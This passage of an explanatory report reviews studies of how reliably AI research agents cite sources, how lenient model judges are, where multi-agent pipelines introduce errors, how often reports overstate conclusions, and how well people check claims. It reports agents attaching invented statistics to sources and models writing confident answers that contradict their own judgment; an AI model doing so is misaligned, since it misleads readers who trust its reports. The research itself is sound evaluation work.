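| *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, MS-Agent | same | 29% |
| *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, TrajectoryKit | same | 7% |

The studies by Li and colleagues and by Onweller and colleagues are the most comparable, because both measure how often a cited source supports the claim. But Li and colleagues check only statements with their own link, which leaves out claims that inherit a citation from another statement. They also search the whole page for the best passage before judging support. Both choices should give higher rates of support.

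The last three rows are lower partly because they measure coverage, which counts a missing citation as a failure. They come from 20 questions, and AI-Q's coverage on the larger set of 50 was 65 per cent, so a difference of several points between two coverage figures means little.

Even the better agents make many unsupported statements in a long report. In the test by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's agent wrote an average of 88 cited statements per report, and Google's wrote 96. At their failure rates, about 19 of OpenAI's statements and 26 of Google's would be unsupported in a typical report. The better agents come close to the stricter human figure of 83 per cent, but most of the other results are well below it. This comparison is approximate because people graded the medical papers and models graded the agents.

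*DEER* and *CompareDR* do not report a comparable support rate. *DEER* combines support with the quality and variety of the sources in one score from 1 to 10. *CompareDR* gives an Evidence score from 0 to 100 that mixes ratings of single reports with comparisons between reports. Its judge looks up only claims that could affect the result. Readers can use these scores to rank agents, but not to estimate what share of citations to trust.

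*DEER* and *CompareDR* both rank OpenAI's agent above those of Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, giving it 7.0 out of 10 and 86 out of 100 respectively. They disagree about the order of the other three, with Alibaba's Qwen agent second of the four in *DEER* and last in *CompareDR*, which used later versions. Onweller and colleagues put every model into the same agent and found Anthropic's models generally ahead of OpenAI's. A ranking of models is therefore a poor guide to the products that companies build on them.

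### How far to trust a model judge

Every rate in the table except the medical baseline depends on a model judge. Hwang and colleagues compared one such judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 15 artificial intelligence researchers. In the first attempt, experts chose which claims to check, and these often differed from the judge's selection, so the verdicts were hard to compare. In the second, experts received 80 claims that the judge had assessed, with the excerpts cited for them.

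The researchers and the judge agreed on whether a claim had full support 69 per cent of the time, and on whether a particular citation supported it 75 per cent of the time. In 85 per cent of the disagreements about full support, the judge passed a claim that the researcher did not. This happened for about 21 of the 80 claims, and the reverse happened for about 4. The judge's coverage figure for these claims would therefore be about 20 percentage points higher than the researchers'.

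This matters most when the judge is used to find errors. Hwang and colleagues report only the rate of agreement, but suppose the researchers judged half of the 80 claims fully supported. The judge would then have passed about 21 of the 40 claims that the researchers rejected, and a person who reread only the claims it flagged would miss more than half of the problems.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Excluding Elicit's claims raised agreement to 75 per cent on full support and 81 per cent on single citations. People also disagree with one another, though apparently less. In *DEER*, two people judging 100 claims reached a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Baethge and Jergas report an average of 0.73 from seven studies. So human disagreement probably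 doesn't explain the whole gap, and it would not explain why the judge was so consistently more lenient.

Subtracting 20 points from every published rate would be a mistake, because a judge's leniency depends on the model, the instructions and the text it receives. The judge used by Onweller and colleagues was told to fail uncertain cases and may have seen only part of each source, so it could have failed claims that the sources support. They adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they give no error rate. When the setup changes, the judge's verdicts need to be compared with people's again.

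Such a comparison also needs enough unsupported claims. The two people in *DEER* found 82 of their 100 claims supported and 5 unsupported. Presumably they could not check the sources for the other 13. A judge that passed every claim would have been right on 82 of the 87 decided claims, or 94 per cent, without catching any errors. Han and colleagues therefore made extra test cases by altering supported claims to make them false. These add errors for a judge to catch, but deliberate alterations may be easier to spot than the errors that agents make themselves.

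The same count also gives the only support rate for agents' claims in these studies that comes from human judges. At 94 per cent, it is much higher than the rates from model judges. The sample is small, and people extracted claims from only two reports, so it can't overturn the other results. But it is another reason to suspect that the lowest automated rates are too low.

Asking people which report they prefer can't replace this kind of test, because a report can please its readers and still cite its sources badly. *CompareDR*'s evaluator matched a reviewer's overall preference in 69 of 80 pairs of reports, and it matched just as many when its scoring left out the results of its source checks. The checks did change individual scores, as in the wine example, so the most likely explanation is that the reviewer's preference depended mostly on other things. In the work by Hwang and colleagues,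 experts' overall preferences agreed with the judge's citation scores on only about 42 per cent of pairs.

### Where the errors enter

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) follows errors through three open-source systems that divide the work among several agents. In AI-Q, a searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report. A model judge compares sentences from each agent with the material that agent received. It looks for four faults:

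- the material doesn't support the sentence, which the paper calls a hallucination;
- the material supports the sentence, but only in a part that had no citation;
- the agent had a citation for the sentence and left it out;
- the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

Text taken from a single page was the most reliable. In AI-Q, 4 per cent of the extracts that the searcher copied had a fault, compared with 62 per cent of the sentences in its summaries of several pages and 71 per cent of those in the researcher's notes. In another system, MS-Agent, summaries of one page at a time had a fault rate of 1 per cent. Errors seem to arise mainly when an agent combines pages and has to keep track of which fact belongs to which source.

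The judge then traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to the agent responsible. In AI-Q, 85 per cent of the errors came from the orchestrator and nearly all the rest from the researcher. MS-Agent's errors came almost equally from its orchestrator and the agent that writes the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, all the errors came from the orchestrator.

The tracing method probably attributes too many faults to the orchestrator, because it starts at the final report and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator drops its citation, the method records only the missing citation, as the orchestrator's fault. The researcher's notes were faulty more than twice as often as the orchestrator's sentences, though the orchestrator doesn't use all of the notes.

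The systems differ more in the kinds of error they make than their coverage rates suggest. Hallucinations made up about 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 11 per cent in MS-Agent's. Most of the other errors were citation faults, and MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95 per cent of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. A failed support check is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim in a TrajectoryKit report, but in an MS-Agent report it often reflects poor record-keeping.

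As is common with model judges, the judge's verdicts sometimes differ from people's. On 50 sentences from AI-Q that people also classified, the judge chose the same category as they did 76 per cent of the time.

The researchers tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes raised coverage from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised coverage to 69.6 per cent and precision to 91.0 per cent. Neither change made the reports noticeably worse in other respects. The standard errors on coverage are 3 to 4 points, so the gains of about 5 points could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using the original extracts is more convincing, and it fits the finding that single-page extracts had the fewest faults.

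## Conclusions drawn from many sources

A report can pass every support check and still end in an overstated conclusion. To see how, add a third study to the invented pair on nurses' naps. Suppose that Harlow and Penn's result in intensive care came from nights when a colleague covered for the sleeping nurse. Osei, as before, found fewer errors on general wards but fifteen minutes of slower responses to alarms after a nap. The new study, by Marsh, found that emergency nurses liked the naps and made as many errors as before. None of the three counted harm to patients. A report on the three might read:

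> Naps reduced medication errors in intensive care (Harlow) and on general wards (Osei), and emergency nurses welcomed them (Marsh). Napping therefore makes night shifts safer throughout the hospital.

All three claims match their cited sources, but the conclusion omits a condition (the covering colleague) and a conflicting result (Marsh found no fall in errors). It also extends a result about medication errors on two kinds of ward to safety in a whole hospital. The missing facts are all in the cited papers, but a checker who opened Marsh only to confirm that nurses welcomed the naps could easily miss the error count.

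A fair version of the conclusion would name the wards, report Marsh's conflicting result and refer to medication errors instead of safety. Adding "may" would not be enough, because readers still wouldn't learn about Marsh's result. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats a claim's strength, scope and status (possible, supported or demonstrated, for example) as separate things to adjust.

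### Scoring a conclusion

In October 2026, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, published a way to measure this fault, which they call smoothing. Their program, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, and keeps every hedge and condition attached to them.
2. For each conclusion, two agents read every document that the report cites, including those it cites for something else. One looks for support, and the other for limits, exceptions and counter-evidence.
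3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, and merges duplicates.
4. It files each piece of evidence under an aspect, so that findings on the same point sit side by side.
5. A model judge reads the conclusion with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 (fair) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

In one report, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that models that handle images as sequences of tokens, as they do words, are more promising than models built around diffusion, which forms an image by gradually removing noise. In the cited paper on Emu3, a token-based model, human raters preferred Emu3's images to those of a diffusion model, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. Another cited paper, on a hybrid called Transfusion, showed that diffusion can compete. The judge gave Luna's conclusion a 4.

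### When an omission matters

Every summary drops detail, and an agent told to look for limits will nearly always find some. If each missing caveat counted as a fault, almost no summary would pass. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore have the judge identify the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. The table gives the scale, with examples from the nap studies.

| Score | Smallest change needed | Illustration |
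|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Naps reduced medication errors on some wards but not on others. |
| 2 | add a caveat | Naps reduced medication errors in intensive care and on general wards. |
| 3 | change the scope, certainty or comparison | Naps reduce medication errors in hospitals. |
| 4 | narrow it substantially or present it as mixed | Naps make night shifts safer throughout the hospital. |
| 5 | replace it | Naps prevent harm to patients. |

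A score of 3 or more counts as material overstatement, meaning correcting the claim would change what a reader takes away from it.

What counts as evidence against a claim depends on its wording. One failure refutes "always works" but not "can work". Counting the evidence on each side is not enough to score a claim. The agents found 61 items supporting and 77 opposing a forecast that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would become "a mainstream component" of training reasoning models. The judge still gave the forecast a 2, because most of the opposing items showed that the method has limits and competing methods, which can also be true of a mainstream method.

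The test still requires judgment, because the importance of an omission depends on how the reader will use the conclusion. Fifteen minutes of slow responses might matter little to a sleep researcher, but a hospital manager deciding who covers the alarms needs to know about them. The research question gives the judge some indication of the purpose, but the judge has no information about the reader.

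### Seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports from seven systems on four sets of 17 to 65 questions each. Four of the systems were OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search, one was Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two were the openly available research agents QUEST and DR Tulu. The ranges cover the four sets.

| System | Conclusions materially overstated (3–5) | Severely overstated (4–5) | Cited pages opened |
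|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | not visible |

Every system materially overstated more than 22 per cent of its conclusions on every set. Gemini's rate was far higher, often because of absolute wording. One of its reports claimed that combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping "ensures" that a forged satellite signal cannot mislead a car. The cited sources showed that the combination often detects such attacks but sometimes fails or reacts late.

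Another recurring fault is joining separate findings into a result that nobody has tested. One report concluded that three techniques for reducing the computation needed to run a model would together keep very large models fast. Each technique had saved computation in some setting, but none of the sources described a test of all three together, and each technique adds some computation of its own.

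Gemini also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, 31 to 49 on average. The extra conflicting evidence it had to reconcile probably doesn't explain its score, because within any one system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more overstated than the rest.

### Checking the judge against people

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system had written each. They gave the same score 58 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 96 per cent. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed with the first rater almost as often, giving the same score 56 per cent of the time and coming within one point 93 per cent.

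Agreement on the flagged conclusions was weaker. The first rater gave 3 or higher to only 62 per cent of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or higher. If that share held for Gemini, a person would confirm material overstatement in between 53 and 58 per cent of its conclusions. This adjustment is rough because the 62 per cent pools three systems and does not account for overstatements that the judge missed.

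The judge also exaggerated the differences between systems. The first rater's average was 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while the judge's averages were 1.71 and 3.04. Two other models tried as judges scored everything higher, and one gave Gemini an average of 4.42. But people and models all ranked Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini last, so that order is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. None of the 73 conclusions came from a Claude model, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the table depends entirely on an OpenAI judge.

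### Pages cited but not opened

Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about 100 words. In 45 of its 65 reports on the largest set of questions, it cited pages without opening any of them. The figures for Claude may understate how much the models read, because Anthropic's search tool returns encrypted page content and the researchers could count only pages that the models fetched in full.

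An extract or abstract can easily leave out a study's limits. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a model to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section was the least confident part, so an agent that reads only the abstract will tend to see the result stated more confidently than it is in the discussion.

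QUEST opened the most pages and still overstated more than half of its conclusions, so opening pages doesn't guarantee a careful conclusion. However, a second model reads each page QUEST visits and returns only what seems relevant to QUEST's current aim, which may filter out the caveats.

In a more direct test, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports on 61 questions again, with the full text of the documents the models had cited, with extra instructions, or with both. The instructions were to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly justified it. The table shows the share of conclusions that the judge found materially overstated.

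| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone did much for Luna, but together they more than halved the rate for both models. A model needs to be shown the caveats and told that they matter. The instructions closely match the faults the judge checks for, so some of the gain may come from wording that fits the judge's criteria.

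A separate check after the model has written its answer can also catch overstatement. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current systems whether anyone had studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted conference papers. The systems often described a related paper as having nearly or fully answered the question, and 34 of 43 such claims were wrong. When the same models checked each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. On questions Zyskind made by altering published ones, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

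Models can often detect an overstatement they have just written. When asked for a plain yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers made clear that the question was unstudied. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their answers, so better models alone may not fix the problem.

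*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports that a checking agent found every overclaim planted in a paper and raised only two false alarms. Planted overclaims may be easier to spot than those a model makes on its own, though.

### Studies the report leaves out

SmoothScore treats the documents a report cites as all the evidence. If the nap report had left Marsh out of its reference list, its conclusion would have scored better. A report can therefore look well calibrated because its writer found, or chose, only the favourable studies. Rereading the cited papers won't reveal an omitted study unless one of them mentions it. The checker has to search again, starting from the question instead of the report's wording, and include terms for the opposite result, such as "no effect" or "slower response".

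Deep research agents probably leave out many of the papers that experts would cite. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys on language models and compared the papers they listed with those the surveys cited. The best, OpenAI's agent, found 20.9 per cent of the cited papers. In a later test of three newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max found 25.1 per cent by listing 171 papers per topic, only 8 per cent of which the surveys had cited.

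These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The surveys cited 53 papers on average and OpenAI's agent listed 35, so even a perfect match would have covered only about two thirds of them. Two experts would also pick different papers, and many omissions would leave the conclusions unchanged. The result is still poor, and the problem extends beyond computing. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT included 11 of the 23 relevant studies on a question about dental implants.

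### Claims without a citation

A claim with no citation gives the checker no source to open. If the claim is the report's own inference, like the sentence about safer night shifts, the checker can compare it with all the cited sources, as SmoothScore does. If it states a new fact, such as how many hospitals already allow naps, the checker has to search for evidence to find out whether it is true.

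*CompareDR* gives separate verdicts on citation and fact, which is useful here. A good source found later can confirm the fact, but the citation still counts as missing because the report didn't include that source. If the search finds nothing, the claim remains unverified, but that doesn't show it is false.

### Retracted sources

Journals sometimes retract, or withdraw, published papers, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. A claim can match a retracted paper word for word and so pass the support check. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, points out that a reader who checks the original text will find the same error there, and that only the retraction notice reveals it. He estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that 79 per cent of them carry no mention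 of the retraction. An AI model did the readings behind that figure, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools in this area.

Models don't reliably identify retracted papers from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models described 82 to 88 per cent of them as not retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, the detailed reasons they gave were usually wrong.

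*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and left out the retraction in more than a third of those. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. (The study also gives the first of these figures as 53, but that can't be right, because Grok 3 and ChatGPT-4o both used the same 59 retracted papers.) DeepSeek-V3 used only one, mainly because it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

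Each question asked which study had reached the retracted paper's conclusion, so a chatbot could hardly answer without naming that paper. The test therefore measures how often chatbots warn their users, not how often retracted work turns up in ordinary answers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. In mid-2025 they asked nine free tools for overviews and relevant articles on the topics of 15 retracted papers. Depending on the tool, the retracted paper appeared without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace, which is marketed for research, did worst. Ten of the papers were the ten most cited retracted articles, which probably made them more likely to appear.

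The remedy is to look up the status of every source, which software can do from the identifier. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) describes the free Retraction Watch database, which Crossref maintains and which also lists corrections and expressions of concern. The lookup has to be recent because a source can be in good standing when a report appears and be retracted a year later. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), half of the retracted clinical trials were retracted more than 21 months after publication.

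*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a simple score for a whole report:

score = 1 − (retracted works used as support without a warning ÷ citations that support a claim)

A report loses no points for citing a retracted paper if it discusses the retraction openly. But a report with 2 unflagged retractions among 40 supporting citations still scores 0.95, even if its main conclusion depends on those two. Whether the conclusion still holds without the retracted sources matters more than how many there are.

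Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, and recalculated the results. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4 per cent of them and its statistical significance in 16.0 per cent. Meta-analyses with few trials changed more often. Other results vary widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted trials made no significant difference, and another in which it altered more than half of 22. An average rate is therefore little help with a particular report, and the checker has to remove the retracted source and see what the remaining sources support.

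## How accurately people check

People usually decide the doubtful cases in a check, and researchers score model judges against human verdicts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often specialists are right by hiding claims with known answers among those they checked.

### The hidden claims

The specialists were PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each wrote research questions on a topic they had published on as first author, and three deep research agents answered the questions. Each specialist then picked the three reports they felt most confident about, one from each agent, and checked about 40 sentences in each. Huang and colleagues favoured sentences that mattered to the argument or that an automatic checker had rejected. The specialists had to judge each sentence against the published literature as a whole, which is harder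 than comparing it with one cited source.

Nearly a quarter of the sentences, 143 in all, were hidden tests. Of these, 23 were genuine sentences that Huang and colleagues had confirmed, and the other 120 were ones they had altered to introduce an error. One alteration swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third called persistence the primary factor linked to language learners' listening scores, when the study had found it was one of several.

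Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly (87 of 143). They knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their errors.

But a checker who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 per cent, because 120 of the 143 claims were wrong. The specialists' score depends mostly on how many planted errors they caught. If they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53 per cent. If they got all 23 wrong, which is hardly plausible, they caught 87, or 73 per cent. So they missed between 27 and 47 per cent of the errors, probably nearer 47.

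Accuracy on an ordinary set of claims could be much higher than 60.8 per cent. Excluding the planted errors, 27 per cent of the sentences in the test were unsupported. On a set with that proportion, a specialist who accepted every supported sentence and caught 53 per cent of the unsupported ones would be right about 87 per cent of the sentences, despite missing nearly half of the unsupported ones.

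The sample is also small. It has 15 reports, three per specialist, which implies only five specialists, so one unusually careful or careless person could shift the result a good deal.

### Judging disputes raised by a machine

The specialists then went through three more rounds, each with a stronger automatic checker than the last. The checker assessed the same claims, and where its verdict differed from the current one, the specialist read its argument and decided whether to change the verdict. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80 per cent, then about 86, and finally 90.9 per cent (130 of 143). After the final round, the specialists had missed at most 13 of the 120 planted errors.

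Huang and colleagues' breakdown of the first of these rounds, converted here into counts, shows where the gain came from:

- The specialist had been wrong and the machine was right on 40 claims. The specialist changed to the correct verdict on 32 of them.
- The specialist had been right and the machine was wrong on 23 claims. The specialist kept the correct verdict on 19 and gave it up on 4.
- Both had been wrong on 16 claims, and none of those verdicts improved.
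- Both had been right on the other 64, and all of those verdicts stayed correct.

Huang and colleagues report that the machine was wrong and misled the specialists on 4 of the 143 hidden claims (2.8 per cent). Those 4 were among the 23 claims where the machine challenged a correct verdict, so it misled the specialists in 17 per cent of such cases. Shared mistakes were more common, making up 16 of the 28 errors left after that round, because a procedure that starts from disagreement can't find an error on which both sides agree.

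The specialists reached the final score of 90.9 per cent with evidence from a strong machine, so it is a poor guide to their unaided skill. They also saw the same claims several times, and no comparison group rechecked the claims without the machine's arguments, so some of the gain may come from rechecking alone. The gain may not require human judgment, either. When Huang and colleagues had one automatic checker settle its disagreements with another, the combined verdicts were more accurate than those of the checker under review.

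### An automatic checker for whole reports

Two of the three machines were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for long reports. It checks a sentence in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different angles.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarises them.
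4. It asks follow-up questions of each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It gives a verdict with reasons, or returns to the search once more if the evidence is too thin.

Older checkers such as SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE were designed for short factual statements. They look for evidence in extracts from search results, which rarely contain everything needed to judge a technical sentence. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking. The table shows results on all 621 test claims. Every row except the last uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. The figures for unsupported claims caught are approximate because they were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

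| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 53% | about 75% | 63% |
| SAFE | 56% | about 80% | 59% |
| FIRE | 59% | about 60% | 42% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | about 20% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76% | about 55% | 11% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | about 75% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | about 80% | 8% |

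DeepFact-Eval caught errors while rejecting few sound claims. SAFE and VeriScore caught about as many errors, but only by rejecting most of the sound claims too. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim. Checking claims in groups is cheaper, but it lowers the share of errors caught from about three quarters to just over half. Huang and colleagues describe the loss as minor, which fits the 7-point fall in accuracy better than the drop in errors caught.

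The comparison probably overstates DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. The specialists had revised their verdicts after reading its arguments, and the test used those revised verdicts as the correct answers, so part of its score measures agreement with its own arguments.

Tests on three older data sets avoid that problem. DeepFact-Eval matched the existing labels for 85 per cent of claims in SciFact, 82 per cent in Factcheck-Bench and 55 per cent in ExpertQA. Huang and colleagues re-examined cases where it disagreed with the label and concluded that many of the labels were wrong, which raised its estimated accuracy to about 95 per cent on SciFact and 93 per cent on Factcheck-Bench. Nobody re-examined the cases where the checker and the label agreed, so these estimates could hardly have gone down. The ExpertQA result is more persuasive because specialists who saw neither verdict rejudged 30 of the disputed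 claims, and they sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. People with relevant expertise had written the original labels, so this is further evidence that experts make a fair number of mistakes when they check claims.

### How often readers open a source

Ordinary readers seldom judge whether a source supports a claim, because they don't open the source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1 per cent of visits. Most of them presumably wanted a quick answer and had no particular reason to doubt it.

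People check more often in experiments, but still not often. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put questions to a chatbot. Those who received citations checked them for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 10 per cent, although they only had to hover over a number to see the web address. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12 per cent, but satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

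People differ widely in how often they open sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from AI answers, half of which were wrong. Four of each person's questions came with sources. On those questions, 189 people never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time. Overall, people opened a source 26 per cent of the time. In a smaller study by the same researchers, where participants explained their thinking aloud, the rate was 64 per cent, so closely observed studies may overstate how often people open sources in everyday use.

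In the *GhostCite* survey, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a false one. Of 75 researchers who used AI, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

### Whether links create trust

Links can raise readers' trust in an answer even when readers don't open them. In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-written search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They randomly varied whether the answers had reference links, and some of the links were broken or led to nothing real. Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links raised both as much as valid ones. Li and Aral found no evidence that people had noticed the invalid references.

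Ding and colleagues found a similar effect with links chosen at random from other people's questions. Readers trusted answers with these links more than answers with no links, but less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People who checked a citation also trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it.

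Votes on rival answers give the same impression. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two answers users preferred. Citations that supported the claim improved an answer's chances (a coefficient of 0.29 in the statistical model), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Researchers seem to judge citations more carefully. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, voters preferred citations that matched the claim and cared less about how many there were. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, a fault readers can notice without opening the sources.

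Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When the AI system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78 per cent of people agreed with it if it had no sources, and 68 per cent if it had them. Sources also made people more likely to accept correct answers. The results probably differ from Li and Aral's because the links in this study were all real and relevant, and people were trying to answer a question correctly, so a source could change their minds.

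When the AI system was wrong, people who opened a source still usually answered incorrectly. They were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them. The benefit of opening a source is uncertain, because the questions were deliberately hard and the people who chose to open one may already have been more careful.

### Passages, quotations and explanations

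A tool can bring the evidence to readers who won't search a long document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. In the study, 162 members of the public saw answers that a model had extracted from articles about endangered animals, and 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the rest had a second model's explanation of the answer. The figures in the last column are approximate and were calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates.

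| Aid | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted (ideal: 70%) | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 72% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 65% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 81% | 87% | about 41% |

People given the explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as people in the other groups. The groups' overall accuracy still differed too little to rule out chance, because people with the explanation accepted almost every answer and most answers were right. The explanation was also the fastest aid, so an evaluation based only on overall accuracy and speed would have favoured it. A tool for checkers should therefore be tested separately on wrong answers.

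The model had instructions to justify each answer, so a model instructed to look for faults might have done less harm. It may also be safer for people to decide before they read a machine's reasons. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study reached their own verdict before they saw a machine's argument, and were mostly not persuaded when it was wrong. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the order made the difference.

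Paragraphs worked well for checking simple facts, such as where a study took place. People with the full text were the most accurate at checking answers that drew on the whole article, such as its main finding, but their lead over people with paragraphs could be due to chance.

People check claims faster when the evidence is shorter. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), three people checked claims in news summaries. They took 31 seconds per claim when the citation pointed to a passage, 14 seconds when it pointed to a shorter stretch of text, and 9 seconds when a different method tied an even shorter stretch to each claim. However, the summaries came from different systems, and the summaries that were checked fastest also had the highest share of fully supported claims (89 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the slowest). Sound claims may simply be quicker to confirm. The test did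 not measure whether people caught more errors.

In *HoT* (2025), models highlighted the key facts in a question and in their own answer. People checked the highlighted answers about 15 seconds faster, but were more likely to accept them, including the wrong ones. The highlights draw attention to the facts the model used and away from anything it missed.

Ordinary software can confirm that an exact quotation appears in the source, but not that it is enough to support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up each clinical claim with quotations from medical guidelines. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 24.9 per cent, largely because it failed to copy the wording exactly. Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but often quoted too little to support the whole claim. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that models forced to cite single sentences sometimes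 chose poorer evidence, and left open whether the benefit to human checkers outweighs that.

The best-supported aid is a few relevant passages with a link to the full text. If an aid saves time, separate evidence is needed that people still find the errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

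### Why people miss errors

Fatigue is an obvious cause of checking errors in a long report. Before the main study, Huang and colleagues checked some reports themselves and noticed that people concentrated well on the first few claims and less well after that. They give no figures for the decline, but because of it they let specialists save their work and return to it later.

Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. In the same trial, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate when checking a report about models that retrieve documents, and a retrieval specialist had the same difficulty with a report on reinforcement learning. Adding a second reader from a neighbouring field helped less than expected, because that reader tended to defer to the first. When that happened, two people appeared to have confirmed a claim that only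 one had judged.

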